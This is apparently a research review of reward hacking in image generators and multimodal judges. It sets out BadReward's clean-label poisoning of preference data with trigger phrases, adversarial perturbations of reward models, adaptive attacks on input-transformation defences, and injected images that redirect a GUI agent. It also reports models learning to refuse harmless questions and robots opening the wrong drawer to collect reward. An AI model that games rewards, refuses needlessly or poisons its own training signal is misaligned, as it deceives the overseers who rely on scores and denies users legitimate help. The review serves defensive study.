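| None (average score) | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Instruction written on | +5.8% | +5.3% | +6.0% |
| Black border | +10.4% | +10.1% | +7.4% |
| Boxes | −1.0% | +1.4% | +4.1% |

The warning hardly changed the gains. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of the black border but made boxes effective where they had previously failed, perhaps because the boxes drew the model's reasoning towards the objects inside them. It also raised the average score for unedited pictures by 0.36 points, more than any single edit raised the average under the standard prompt. The most effective of those edits, the black border, added 0.14.

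## Reinforcement learning of image generators against a reward model

Training an image generator against a reward model often raises its scores but makes its pictures worse. Most of the documented faults are easy to see, such as garish colours, excess texture, stripes and malformed bodies. Some generators also produce grid-like noise, which is closer to the faint perturbations an attacker would use. But no published experiment appears to show a generator raising its score through changes that people can't see.

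### Training on the reward's gradient

Direct fine-tuning treats the generator and the reward model as one long calculation, from the generator's weights to the pixels and from the pixels to the score. The chain rule then gives the effect of each weight θⱼ on the score s:

∂s/∂θⱼ = a₁ × ∂v₁/∂θⱼ + a₂ × ∂v₂/∂θⱼ + … + aₙ × ∂vₙ/∂θⱼ

Here ∂vᵢ/∂θⱼ is the change in pixel value vᵢ per unit change in the weight θⱼ, and aᵢ is the slope of the score with respect to that pixel value. The slopes a₁ to aₙ are the gradient used in a white-box attack, but training uses them to change the weights instead of the pixels.

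Training gives less control over the pixels than an attacker has, because changing the generator's weights changes many pixels at once and affects every picture it makes. Most generators also work on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. Developers typically keep this decoder fixed (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*), so training can lead only to patterns that the decoder can produce.

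These limits may not prevent a generator from learning one faint pattern and adding it to every image. Similar universal perturbations raised scores on several quality metrics in Antsiferova and colleagues' benchmark.

The direct methods differ in how far back they send the gradient through the steps that turn noise into a picture. Kim and Sim compare ReFL with DRaFT, AlignProp and DRTune. DRaFT, as they ran it, sends the gradient through only the last step, AlignProp through a random number of final steps, and DRTune through a tenth of the steps, evenly spaced. The last steps mostly fill in detail, so DRaFT may be especially likely to learn to raise the reward through changes in texture.

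Judges that write their scores as text don't fit this approach well, because written scores have no useful gradient. But at least one method already adjusts a generator by backpropagating gradients through a vision-language model.

### Training on scores alone

Policy-gradient methods need only the score, so they work with any scorer. The best known is Flow-GRPO, which adapts a method for training language models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO or apply it to new tasks.

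For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures, adding fresh random noise along the way so that they differ. The reward model scores the finished pictures, and picture i receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (score of picture i − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then makes the random steps that led to above-average pictures more likely, and the others less likely.

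Dividing by the standard deviation makes tiny score differences count as much as large ones. Four pictures that score 30.0, 30.1, 30.2 and 30.3 receive the same advantages as four that score 20, 25, 30 and 35. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that CLIPScore and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, barely distinguish between pictures made from the same prompt. Meaningless differences can therefore drive most of the training. In a group with such close scores, a faint pattern that adds a tenth of a point would be a strong training signal.

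An image generator can be trained to follow a reward model's gradient approximately without access to that gradient. For two similar pictures, the score difference Δs is roughly the sum of the pixel differences, each multiplied by the score's slope with respect to that pixel. Multiplying the picture difference by Δs gives a step towards the higher-scoring picture, and averaging many such steps gives a rough estimate of a direction that raises the score. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea as a training method. The training runs lasted up to 1,000 rounds of 432 pairs, or 864,000 scored pictures. For comparison, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack on commercial models used about 121 queries per picture.

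However, the estimate covers only the ways the generator's pictures already vary. If no picture contains a trace of some adversarial pattern, the scores can't show that the pattern would raise the reward. Direct fine-tuning could still find it if some change in the generator's weights produces it. In theory, direct fine-tuning is therefore more likely to find invisible perturbations.

There is some early evidence that direct methods favour fine patterns. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), ReFL quickly raised ImageReward scores, but the generator learned to make over-detailed pictures with high-frequency noise, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel.

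*Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links over-sharpening and grid artefacts to two effects in DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method closely related to Flow-GRPO. First, DanceGRPO starts every picture in a group from the same noise. The pictures then share a layout and differ mainly in detail, so the scores mostly give feedback about detail. Second, training reinforces the random noise that happened to precede high scores, so the generator can learn to reproduce some of that noise.

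### Reward sharpness

If reward hacking is an adversarial attack, as Kim and Sim describe it, hacked pictures should lie where the reward is steep. They tested this by training Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open generator, against the reward model HPSv2 with DRaFT. Throughout training, they compared held-out scores with HPSv2's reward sharpness, which is the largest drop in its score that a slight change to a picture can cause.

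The held-out scores tended to be lower when the reward was sharper, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits the theory, but sharpness and the scores would also correlate if sharpness rose and picture quality fell for separate reasons during training.

Kim and Sim's remedy, RSA-FT, gives a more direct test. It trains the generator on the worst reward near each picture instead of the reward at the picture itself:

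choose θ to maximise the average of min r(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ < ρ

where r is the reward, x is a generated picture and ρ limits the length of the perturbation δ. They estimate the minimum with one step against the gradient. For a small ρ, this gives

min r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) − ρ × √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

so the generator gains from a high reward but pays for a steep one. RSA-FT also perturbs the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward, then updates the generator from there.

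The table gives average scores on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. Each arrow runs from ordinary training to training with RSA-FT.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (trained on) | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 32.02 | 20.35 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
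| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

The rows for trained models come from the paper's ablation table. The paper's main table lists DRTune's final ImageReward score as 1.452, but the ablation table and the text both list it as 0.903.

RSA-FT raised every score, but by very different amounts. AlignProp's PickScore rose by 1.18. If two images differed by that much, the model would predict a 76% preference for the higher-scoring one. DRTune's PickScore rose by only 0.01, and for a difference that small the prediction would be 50%.

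The training reward also rose in every case. If RSA-FT had only stopped the generator from exploiting HPSv2, that reward should have fallen or stayed level. RSA-FT therefore seems to improve the optimisation in general, which could account for some of the held-out gains.

The held-out scores also show little reward hacking for RSA-FT to reduce. Even without RSA-FT, seven of the eight held-out averages are above those of the original generator, and only AlignProp's PickScore is below. On Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator, DRTune raised HPSv2.1 from 30.48 to 31.31, while PickScore fell from 22.40 to 22.33. With RSA-FT, PickScore was 22.41. These differences are small, and Kim and Sim don't report how much they would vary between training runs.

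The held-out scorers only approximate human preferences and may share HPSv2's weaknesses, so Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images. The participants preferred those from RSA-FT, but Kim and Sim say the study is too small for firm conclusions.

RSA-FT doesn't make HPSv2 harder to attack, because the reward model's weights stay the same. The neighbourhood it considers is also tiny, with Kim and Sim setting its radius, ρ, to 0.01. If the formula is read as written, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over a 512-by-512 image moves each value by about 0.003 of a step, where one step is 1/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move every value by eight steps.

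### Visible faults that scorers miss

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator from DeepSeek, separately on four rewards: HPSv2, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a multimodal judge of whether the picture matches the prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the detector. Each reward mostly improved scores of its own kind. Training on the detector or the judge led to simple scenes built around one object, and the images scored lower for looks and technical quality. All four set-ups produced images with visible structural faults.

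To find out why training didn't remove these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair came from the same prompt, but only one had obvious artefacts. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the clean picture, with a tie counting as half.

| Scorer | Preferred the clean picture |
|---|---|
| MANIQA | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 53% |
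| Multimodal judge used in training | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so HPSv2 did no better than chance. MANIQA did clearly worse than chance, although Antsiferova and colleagues had named it among the metrics most resistant to attack. Resistance to small perturbations evidently doesn't ensure that a metric can detect a malformed hand.

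Hong and colleagues built the scorer ArtifactReward by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and using the probability of "no", relative to "yes", as the score. They used an automatic search to improve the wording of the question, based on about 200 labelled pictures, and didn't retrain the model. They don't say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from this search, so the 80% may be too high.

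They then added ArtifactReward to each training setup and had GPT-4o grade the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. Grades run from 0 to 1, and consistency with the prompt counts for 70% of the overall grade. These are the results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
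| HPSv2 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
| HPSv2 + detector | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| HPSv2 + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.523 |

ArtifactReward made the pictures more realistic but lowered GPT-4o's ratings of their attractiveness, probably because it discouraged the vivid colours that HPSv2 scores highly. Adding ArtifactReward to training that already combined HPSv2 with the detector improved the overall grade only slightly.

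Of the eight combinations of model size and original reward, only the larger model trained on HPSv2 got a lower overall grade after training than before. If GPT-4o's grade is used as the measure of true quality, the other seven don't meet the definition of hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, even though their pictures contain obvious faults. GPT-4o may also miss some of those faults.

ArtifactReward could also become a target, because it is based on a yes-or-no probability from the same open model whose "Yes" answers Wang and colleagues manipulated with perturbations of 8/255. Janus-Pro is a poor test of whether training would find such perturbations, because it builds images from a fixed list of image tokens, which limits its control over individual pixels.

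### Combining rewards and limiting drift

Averaging several rewards helps when their weaknesses differ. A change that raises one score but lowers another barely raises the average, while a change that raises all of them is still rewarded just as much. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues' pictures got better grades with HPSv2 and the detector together than with either alone, but they were still oversaturated and distorted, since neither reward reliably penalised those faults.

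Extra rewards can also slow learning. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, using a text reader as the reward. Replacing a fifth of that reward with scores from an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward made the generator learn much more slowly.

GARDO uses the additional scorers only to identify pictures whose training reward may be wrong. For each picture in a batch, it compares the share of other pictures that it outscores on the training reward with its average share on the two other scorers. GARDO then penalises drift from a reference version of the generator on only the roughly 10% of pictures with the largest gaps. It also updates the reference during training and gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

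The table shows results after 600 training steps. HPSv3 played no part in the training.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No drift penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Drift penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO kept almost all of the gain in text accuracy without lowering the held-out score. The run that penalized every picture also skipped dividing by the standard deviation, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test by He and colleagues, skipping the division alone raised HPSv3 only from 8.11 to 8.32.

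In principle, GARDO could also detect that a generator had found an invisible pattern, if the pattern raised only the training reward. It would miss a pattern that also raised the scores from the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The experiment doesn't test either case, because it targets a text reader, which is very different from a preference model.

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes a fault in the training method. Flow-GRPO has a safety limit meant to stop the generator from becoming too confident in high-scoring pictures. The paper reports that the limit almost never applied to those pictures, because the probability ratios it checks were systematically too low. GRPO-Guard corrects the ratios and balances the updates across steps.

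To check for hacking, Wang, Liang and colleagues averaged three preference scorers, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with the original generator's level set to 1.00. After Flow-GRPO training on text accuracy, the average fell to 0.88. With GRPO-Guard, it was 0.99 at nearly the same text accuracy (0.93 against 0.94). When the reward was GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects, the average was 0.84 without GRPO-Guard and 0.89 with it. They acknowledge that GRPO-Guard can't remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward model.

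Their results also show that scores from held-out models can rise while the pictures get worse. When they trained on PickScore with ordinary Flow-GRPO, the average score from the other three scorers rose to 1.16, but they found that the generator drew nearly the same face every time and distorted people's bodies. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar set-up and had people compare pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after it was trained on PickScore with Flow-GRPO. People judged the trained generator's pictures more attractive but lower in image quality. Higher scores from several preference models are therefore weak evidence that a generator isn't exploiting the one it was trained on.

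### Whether training finds invisible changes

Most documented reward hacks are visible, even in recent work. In *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026), two direct methods trained on HPSv2.1 often produced unnatural pictures, and two others sometimes gave animals human-like faces. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) reports that direct fine-tuning introduced drastic artefacts, which accounted for much of the rise in reward.

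Excess texture is a more ambiguous case. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) shows that policy-gradient training on PickScore or HPSv2 often fills pictures with too much detail, and *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns. People can see the extra detail, but it could come with a fainter component that they miss and that adds to the score.

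Grid patterns are the closest known match for a faint perturbation. Wang, Liang and colleagues show horizontal and vertical stripes in pictures from a generator trained with DanceGRPO. McAllister and colleagues saw grid-like noise appear and disappear during long Flow-GRPO training. They attribute this to noisy updates, which push the generator in random directions as well as towards a higher reward. If they are right, the grids are a side effect of the training method and may not affect the reward model's scores. The researchers noticed these patterns by looking at the pictures, so the patterns weren't invisible.

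Training has no perturbation budget, so a generator can use any change that raises the score, and large visible changes often raise it more than faint ones. This may be why visible hacks dominate, though a generator could learn faint ones at the same time.

The published record is also biased towards visible faults, because researchers usually discover reward hacking when pictures look wrong or held-out scores fall. If a generator added an invisible pattern that raised both the reward and the held-out scores, its results would look like a success. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that invisible hacking doesn't happen.

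A better test would remove faint detail and see how much of the score goes with it. Let v be a picture from the original generator, v′ one from the trained generator for the same prompt, and f a light filter, such as high-quality JPEG compression. The part of the rise that depends on the filtered detail is

[s(v′) − s(f(v′))] − [s(v) − s(f(v))]

Suppose training raises the average score from 29 to 33, and filtering lowers the average by 0.2 points for the original pictures and 2.2 for the new ones. Then 2.0 of the 4.0 points gained depend on detail that the filter removes. If people also can't tell the filtered pictures from the unfiltered ones, that half of the gain comes from detail they can't see. A small difference between the two drops would be less conclusive because some faint patterns survive compression, so researchers would need to try several filters.

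Researchers could also look for a pattern that the trained generator adds to many pictures and add it to ordinary photographs, changing each pixel value by at most, say, 2/255 of its range. If the pattern raised the photographs' scores more than random noise of the same size did, it would be a universal perturbation.

Neither test shows whether the generator learned the pattern because it was rewarded. Researchers could check this by repeating the training with the scores shuffled within each group, so that the scores carry no information about the pictures. If the same pattern appeared, the training method would be the likely cause, as McAllister and colleagues suspect for their grids. If it appeared only with the real scores, the reward model would be the cause.

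## Poisoned preference images and agents rewarded for what a camera or screen shows

A generator in training can only exploit errors that its reward model already makes. Someone who contributes images to the preference data can add new errors, and Duan and colleagues did this with pixel changes that annotators almost never noticed. Robots and models that answer questions about images also get rewards they haven't earned, but no published case involves image changes too faint to see.

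### How correct labels can teach a wrong preference

Duan and colleagues' BadReward attack makes a reward model favour a particular concept whenever the prompt contains a trigger phrase. In one test, the trigger was "fruit" and the concept was strawberries. The attacker submits a good picture of fruit without strawberries and a worse picture. Annotators prefer the good one, so the label is correct. But the attacker has slightly altered the good picture so that the reward model's encoder gives it nearly the same vector as a picture of strawberries.

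As long as the encoder stays frozen during training, it gives the rest of the reward model nearly the same input for the altered picture as for a picture of real strawberries. Annotators preferred the altered picture, so training raises its score, and the scores of real strawberry pictures rise too. After that, ordinary pictures of strawberries score too highly for prompts about fruit, and the attacker no longer needs to alter any pixels.

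### Effects on reward models and generators

Duan and colleagues started from 44,900 human comparisons published by Rapidata and poisoned 2% of them, or about 900 pairs. They trained two reward models, one built on CLIP and the other with ImageReward's design, and measured how often each scored a picture with the concept above one without it. Finally, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO against a poisoned reward model and used votes from three vision-language models to judge whether the concept appeared in the generated pictures.

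Each arrow in the table runs from the clean model to the poisoned one.

| Trigger and concept | CLIP-based model prefers concept | ImageReward prefers concept | Generator draws concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident, blood | 25.8% → 97.6% | 7.8% → 89.8% | 4.7% → 92.6% |
| Attractive lady, black skin | 43.7% → 96.8% | 35.2% → 98.4% | 1.6% → 67.6% |
| CEO, bald | 49.2% → 95.3% | 34.9% → 94.5% | 9.4% → 64.8% |
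| Fruit, strawberry | 55.5% → 100% | 52.3% → 98.4% | 6.3% → 89.8% |
| Cat, anime style | 45.3% → 91.4% | 38.2% → 88.3% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
| Old, eyeglasses | 50.8% → 89.8% | 53.9% → 89.1% | 7.8% → 87.5% |

The poison even overcame the clean models' bias against blood. SDXL, an older generator, generated the target concepts 52% to 86% of the time after the same kind of training.

The anime cats show a limit of the attack. The poisoned reward models favoured them, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a generator already sometimes produces, and the clean Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew none in 256 attempts. The poisoned pairs also worked without a separate reward model. When Duan and colleagues trained the generators directly on the preferences, a method called DPO, the concept appeared in up to 96.9% of pictures.

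Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the poisoning. On general prompts, it changed average CLIPScore and PickScore by less than 1%. On prompts with a trigger, PickScore fell by 5% to 6%, but a developer would have to know which prompts to try.

### Perturbation size and visibility

Duan and colleagues tried budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They report in the text that manipulation of the reward model peaked at 8/255, but in a figure caption they describe the effect as appearing above that value. The distance between the altered picture's vector and the target's fell sharply as the budget grew, then levelled off from about 8/255. Smaller changes apparently could not bring the two vectors close enough. Ganz and Elad needed only 2/255 to inflate CLIP scores, but they only had to move a picture's vector towards a text's, which may be easier than matching another picture's whole vector.

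At 8/255, the average SSIM between the altered and original pictures was about 0.90, and the average LPIPS distance was 0.22 to 0.23. This LPIPS distance is more than three times the 0.067 that Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured at the same budget, assuming both teams used the same version of LPIPS. Someone comparing the two pictures side by side might well see a difference.

Annotators never see the original, though, so the altered picture only has to avoid looking suspicious by itself. Duan and colleagues had three people judge each of 120 pairs. The group preferred the altered picture to the worse one in 91.7% of pairs and flagged only 0.8% of the altered pictures as anomalous, although one annotator flagged 7.5%. The study is small, but Wang and colleagues reported no comparable check with people for their attacks on judges.

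### Defences against poisoned data

Duan and colleagues tested six statistical detectors on the preference data. The best one measured how unusual the preferred picture's vector was. When set to wrongly flag 1% of clean pairs, it caught 6.4% of the poisoned ones, and at 5% it caught 23.8%. These rates may be optimistic, because different generators made the clean and poisoned pictures and the detector may have picked up on that difference. Relabeling the pairs by hand doesn't help, because the labels are already correct.

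Filters on the generator's output worked only for content they were built to block. One of the two filters, Q16, cut the share of pictures with blood from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three quarters of all the pictures. For the other five concepts, neither filter lowered the share by more than three percentage points. These concepts included a bald CEO, which a filter for unsafe content isn't designed to reject.

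The clean-label attack depends on the attacker knowing the encoder, and the experiments kept that encoder frozen. PickScore's developers fine-tuned CLIP itself, which could move the altered picture's vector away from the target's during training, so the results don't show how well BadReward would work on PickScore. Some developers also use vision-language models to label preference pairs. Duan and colleagues did not test whether such a model would choose the altered picture, as people did.

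### Reward hacking when the image is fixed

A model trained to answer questions about images can't change the pixels, but it can still exploit a reward that doesn't check its answer against the image. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. Each model was given an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

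The experiment compared three rewards. The outcome-only reward checked whether the model had refused and whether the question was labelled as risky. The answer-aware reward added points for words shared with a reference answer. The evidence-aware reward also gave points for naming things in the image, based on word matches with a prepared list. A much larger Qwen model then judged which responses were hacks, such as needless refusals. The table gives the share of hacks on clearly harmless or risky questions.

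| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The arithmetic of the outcome-only reward explains much of the needless refusing. A refusal earned 3 points on a risky question and lost 1.5 on a harmless one, and answering had the opposite effect. With the 234 risky and 415 harmless questions in the training set, refusing everything would earn an average of

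(234 × 3 − 415 × 1.5) / 649 ≈ +0.12

while answering everything would earn −0.12. Small adjustments for length also favoured short replies. A model that ignored every image could therefore do better by refusing. Adding ambiguous questions raised the smallest model's hacking rate under this reward to 48.1%.

Larger models hacked less, but even the 32-billion-parameter model gave worse responses than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases under the outcome-only reward. Adding a reward for visual evidence made hacking slightly worse at every size, since a model can mention objects without using them in its answer. In a separate test on charts, a vision-language judge checked the evidence, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more reliable checker, but the task also changed between the two tests, and they trained with the same judge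 model that they used to evaluate safety answers.

They also compared three training algorithms under an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. All these rates are based on an AI judge's verdicts, without large-scale human checking.

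### Robots scored from camera frames

A robot has more influence over its judge, because its actions determine what the camera records. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for training and testing judges that rate a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5, based on a video of the attempt. On 2,831 test episodes, the ratings from the paper's 8-billion-parameter model, RoboReward 8B, were off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.

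They also used the model as the reward for a real robot arm. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when training on human rewards. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% on human rewards. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the 10-point gap on the drawer task is only two trials. A robot can evidently learn useful behaviour from video-based rewards, even when the scoring has sizeable errors.

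Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *CriticHack* that a rising success rate can hide reward hacking. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using either RoboReward 8B or Robometer as the reward model. The simulator recorded which drawer moved. The table shows changes in percentage points from a starting policy that succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

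| Training reward | Success | Failed by opening wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

On a physical robot, the rate of these failures was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalises drift from the starting policy. At the optimum,

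new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As an illustration, take successes, wrong-drawer failures and other failures with starting shares of 17%, 14% and 69%, rewards of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10, and β = 1. The new shares are about 24%, 18% and 58%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score below successes, because most of what they replace scores far lower.

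This also explains how a reward model can pass an accuracy test. Robometer ranked successes above failures with an overall AUROC of 0.850, but easy failures dominated that figure. Its AUROC for ranking successes above wrong-drawer failures was 0.539, little better than guessing.

For the corrected frames in the table, Luo and colleagues redrew each scene with every object not mentioned in the instruction returned to its starting place. The robot then gained nothing from moving the wrong drawer. This works when developers can render the scene again, as they can in simulation.

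In *CriticHack*, the robot visibly changed the scene. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more complete failure, also without faint pixel changes. A policy trained on rewards from a general vision-language model collected more and more reward for an assembly task it never completed.

### Harmless changes to wording and presentation

Judges can also change their verdict when the robot's behaviour stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept each robot video fixed and reworded the goal across 2,390 sets of video and paraphrases. They counted how often a judge rated the same video as a failure (1 or 2) under one wording and a success (4 or 5) under another.

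Replacing words in the instruction with synonyms produced conflicting verdicts on 15% of videos with GPT-5.1, 48% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3% with RoboReward 8B. Describing an action's result instead of the action, or the reverse, did so on 30%, 61% and 11%. These rates count a video if any two of its wordings received conflicting verdicts, so they overstate the risk from a single rewording. A single paraphrase of the second kind reversed GPT-5.1's verdict on the original instruction about 10% of the time.

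Jeung and colleagues reduced the problem by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a penalty on score differences between paraphrases. Its rate of contradictory verdicts on the harder rewordings fell from 20.0% to 5.7%. Much of that drop probably came from learning to score robot videos at all, since RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter model reached 8.6% without the penalty.

The robot normally can't choose the wording of its instruction, so this is more a reliability problem than a way for it to inflate its score. Changes in how the frames are presented are closer to the question of imperceptible image changes. An abstract for *GridWM-Judge*, a test built on simple grid-world games, described judges' verdicts as brittle to harmless changes in wording, frame order and rendering.

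The full paper supports a weaker conclusion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, changed the order of frames, added noise and altered the visual style. Some verdicts became wrong and others right, but none of 180 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The main accuracy figures differ by multiples of about 1/18, which suggests roughly 18 episodes per model, too few to detect modest effects.

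The format of the frames seemed to matter more. GPT-4o accepted 28% of successful episodes when it received the frames as one composite image and 78% when it received them separately. The prompts also differed between formats, though, and ten models were, on average, not significantly better at telling successes from failures in either format (p = 0.063).

Zhang and colleagues have firmer evidence that judges misread the images. They tested GPT-5.4 on 98 pairs, each with a successful episode and a failed variant of it. The model judged both episodes correctly in 47% of pairs from pixels and in 77% when given the simulator's record of the game.

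### Faint perturbations of a judge's frames

No published study appears to have tested imperceptible changes to the frames given to a robot or computer-agent judge. The closest test is in *RARM* (2026), whose robot reward model gave stable progress estimates under glare, a green tint, a black box or a tilted viewpoint. Those changes were visible and not optimised to raise the score, and the test used a single successful episode.

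Related attacks target the agent instead of its judge. *BadWAM* (2026) makes small changes to camera frames so that a robot fails its task, and explicitly excludes reward hacking. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025), one slightly altered image on a web page led a computer agent to open a promotional site instead of a playlist. The agent worked from screenshots, so the alteration still had an effect after being displayed and captured. A judge scoring the same screenshots would also receive the altered pixels, but this doesn't mean its score would rise.

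A robot can move objects but can't set individual pixels in a camera's view, so it would struggle to produce a precise faint pattern. A computer agent has much finer control because it can open an image file on the screen. Some judges already check more than the screen. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) first reviews an agent's screenshots and, if they are inconclusive, runs commands on the computer to check the result. An altered screenshot could still mislead this verifier if it made the first review seem conclusive.

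Researchers could test the robot case now, because the weights of RoboReward 8B are public. They could add a faint perturbation to videos of attempts already recorded as failures, where any resulting increase in score would be undeserved.

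## Defences that transform, randomise or average the input

Developers can defend an existing scorer without retraining it by altering each picture before scoring. An attacker tunes a faint perturbation to one exact input, so a small alteration may disrupt it while leaving the scene intact. In published tests, several such defences work well against attackers who don't know about them. An attacker who knows the defence can often recover much of the lost effect by accounting for the alteration when optimising the perturbation.

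### What each transformation removes

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and describes each one as a mix of patterns, from smooth shading to fine checkerboards. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones, so faint detail often rounds to zero. Blurring replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbours. This mostly cancels changes that alternate from pixel to pixel, but it barely affects a perturbation that brightens a whole patch of sky by a few intensity levels.

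Random cropping keeps only a randomly placed part of the picture, which the scorer then usually enlarges to its normal input size. This shifts and stretches the perturbation, so values tuned for one position in the encoder's input end up at another. A crop can also remove an object that the caption mentions.

Diffusion-based denoising adds enough random noise to an image to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and redraw the fine detail. The model invents some of that detail, so it could repair a malformed hand in a generated image, and the judge would grade the repaired image instead of the one submitted.

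### Averaging over altered copies

A scorer can also grade several randomly altered copies of a picture and average the results:

S(v) = (1/K) × [s(T₁(v)) + s(T₂(v)) + … + s(T_K(v))]

Here T₁ to T_K are random alterations, such as K different crops. With averaging, a perturbation has to raise the score on most copies at once, although averaging does not remove the perturbation from any of them.

When a scorer averages its scores over K copies of an image, the attacker works, to first order, with the average of K gradients. In the earlier worked example, the largest possible rise in score was 1.0. With 16 copies, it stays at 1.0 if all the gradients agree. It falls to about 0.2 if the gradients are equally large at every pixel value but have independent random signs, because they mostly cancel. Gradients from copies of the same picture probably fall somewhere between these two cases, so averaging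 should help but not remove the problem.

*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) used averaging to stop an image generator from exploiting CLIP. The method searches the inputs of BigGAN, an existing generator, for a picture with a high CLIP score for a given text. In one example, the search started from a picture of a dog, and the text described a cat. The CLIP score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, in slightly different colours. The search turned the dog into a white cat when the score was averaged over copies of the picture with random changes in colour, position and size and with random patches blanked out.

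The example shows that averaging can push a generator towards real changes in content. It is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because the attack Liu and colleagues describe takes a single gradient step, and an attacker can take many smaller ones.

### How an adaptive attacker responds

An attacker who knows the defence can optimise the perturbation for altered copies too:

choose δ to maximise the average of s(T(v + δ)) over random T, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

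In expectation over transformation, the attacker draws several random alterations at each step and averages the gradients across them. The attacker only needs to know what kind of alteration the judge uses, not the particular random draw.

A gradient-based attacker has to compute gradients through the defence's alteration of the image. This is easy for blurring and cropping, because each output value is a weighted sum of input values. JPEG compression is harder because its rounding step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so attackers replace that step with a smooth approximation. Diffusion models have usable gradients, but computing them through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory and time. If an attack fails because of gradient problems like these, the defence can look stronger than it is.

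### Results on a multimodal judge

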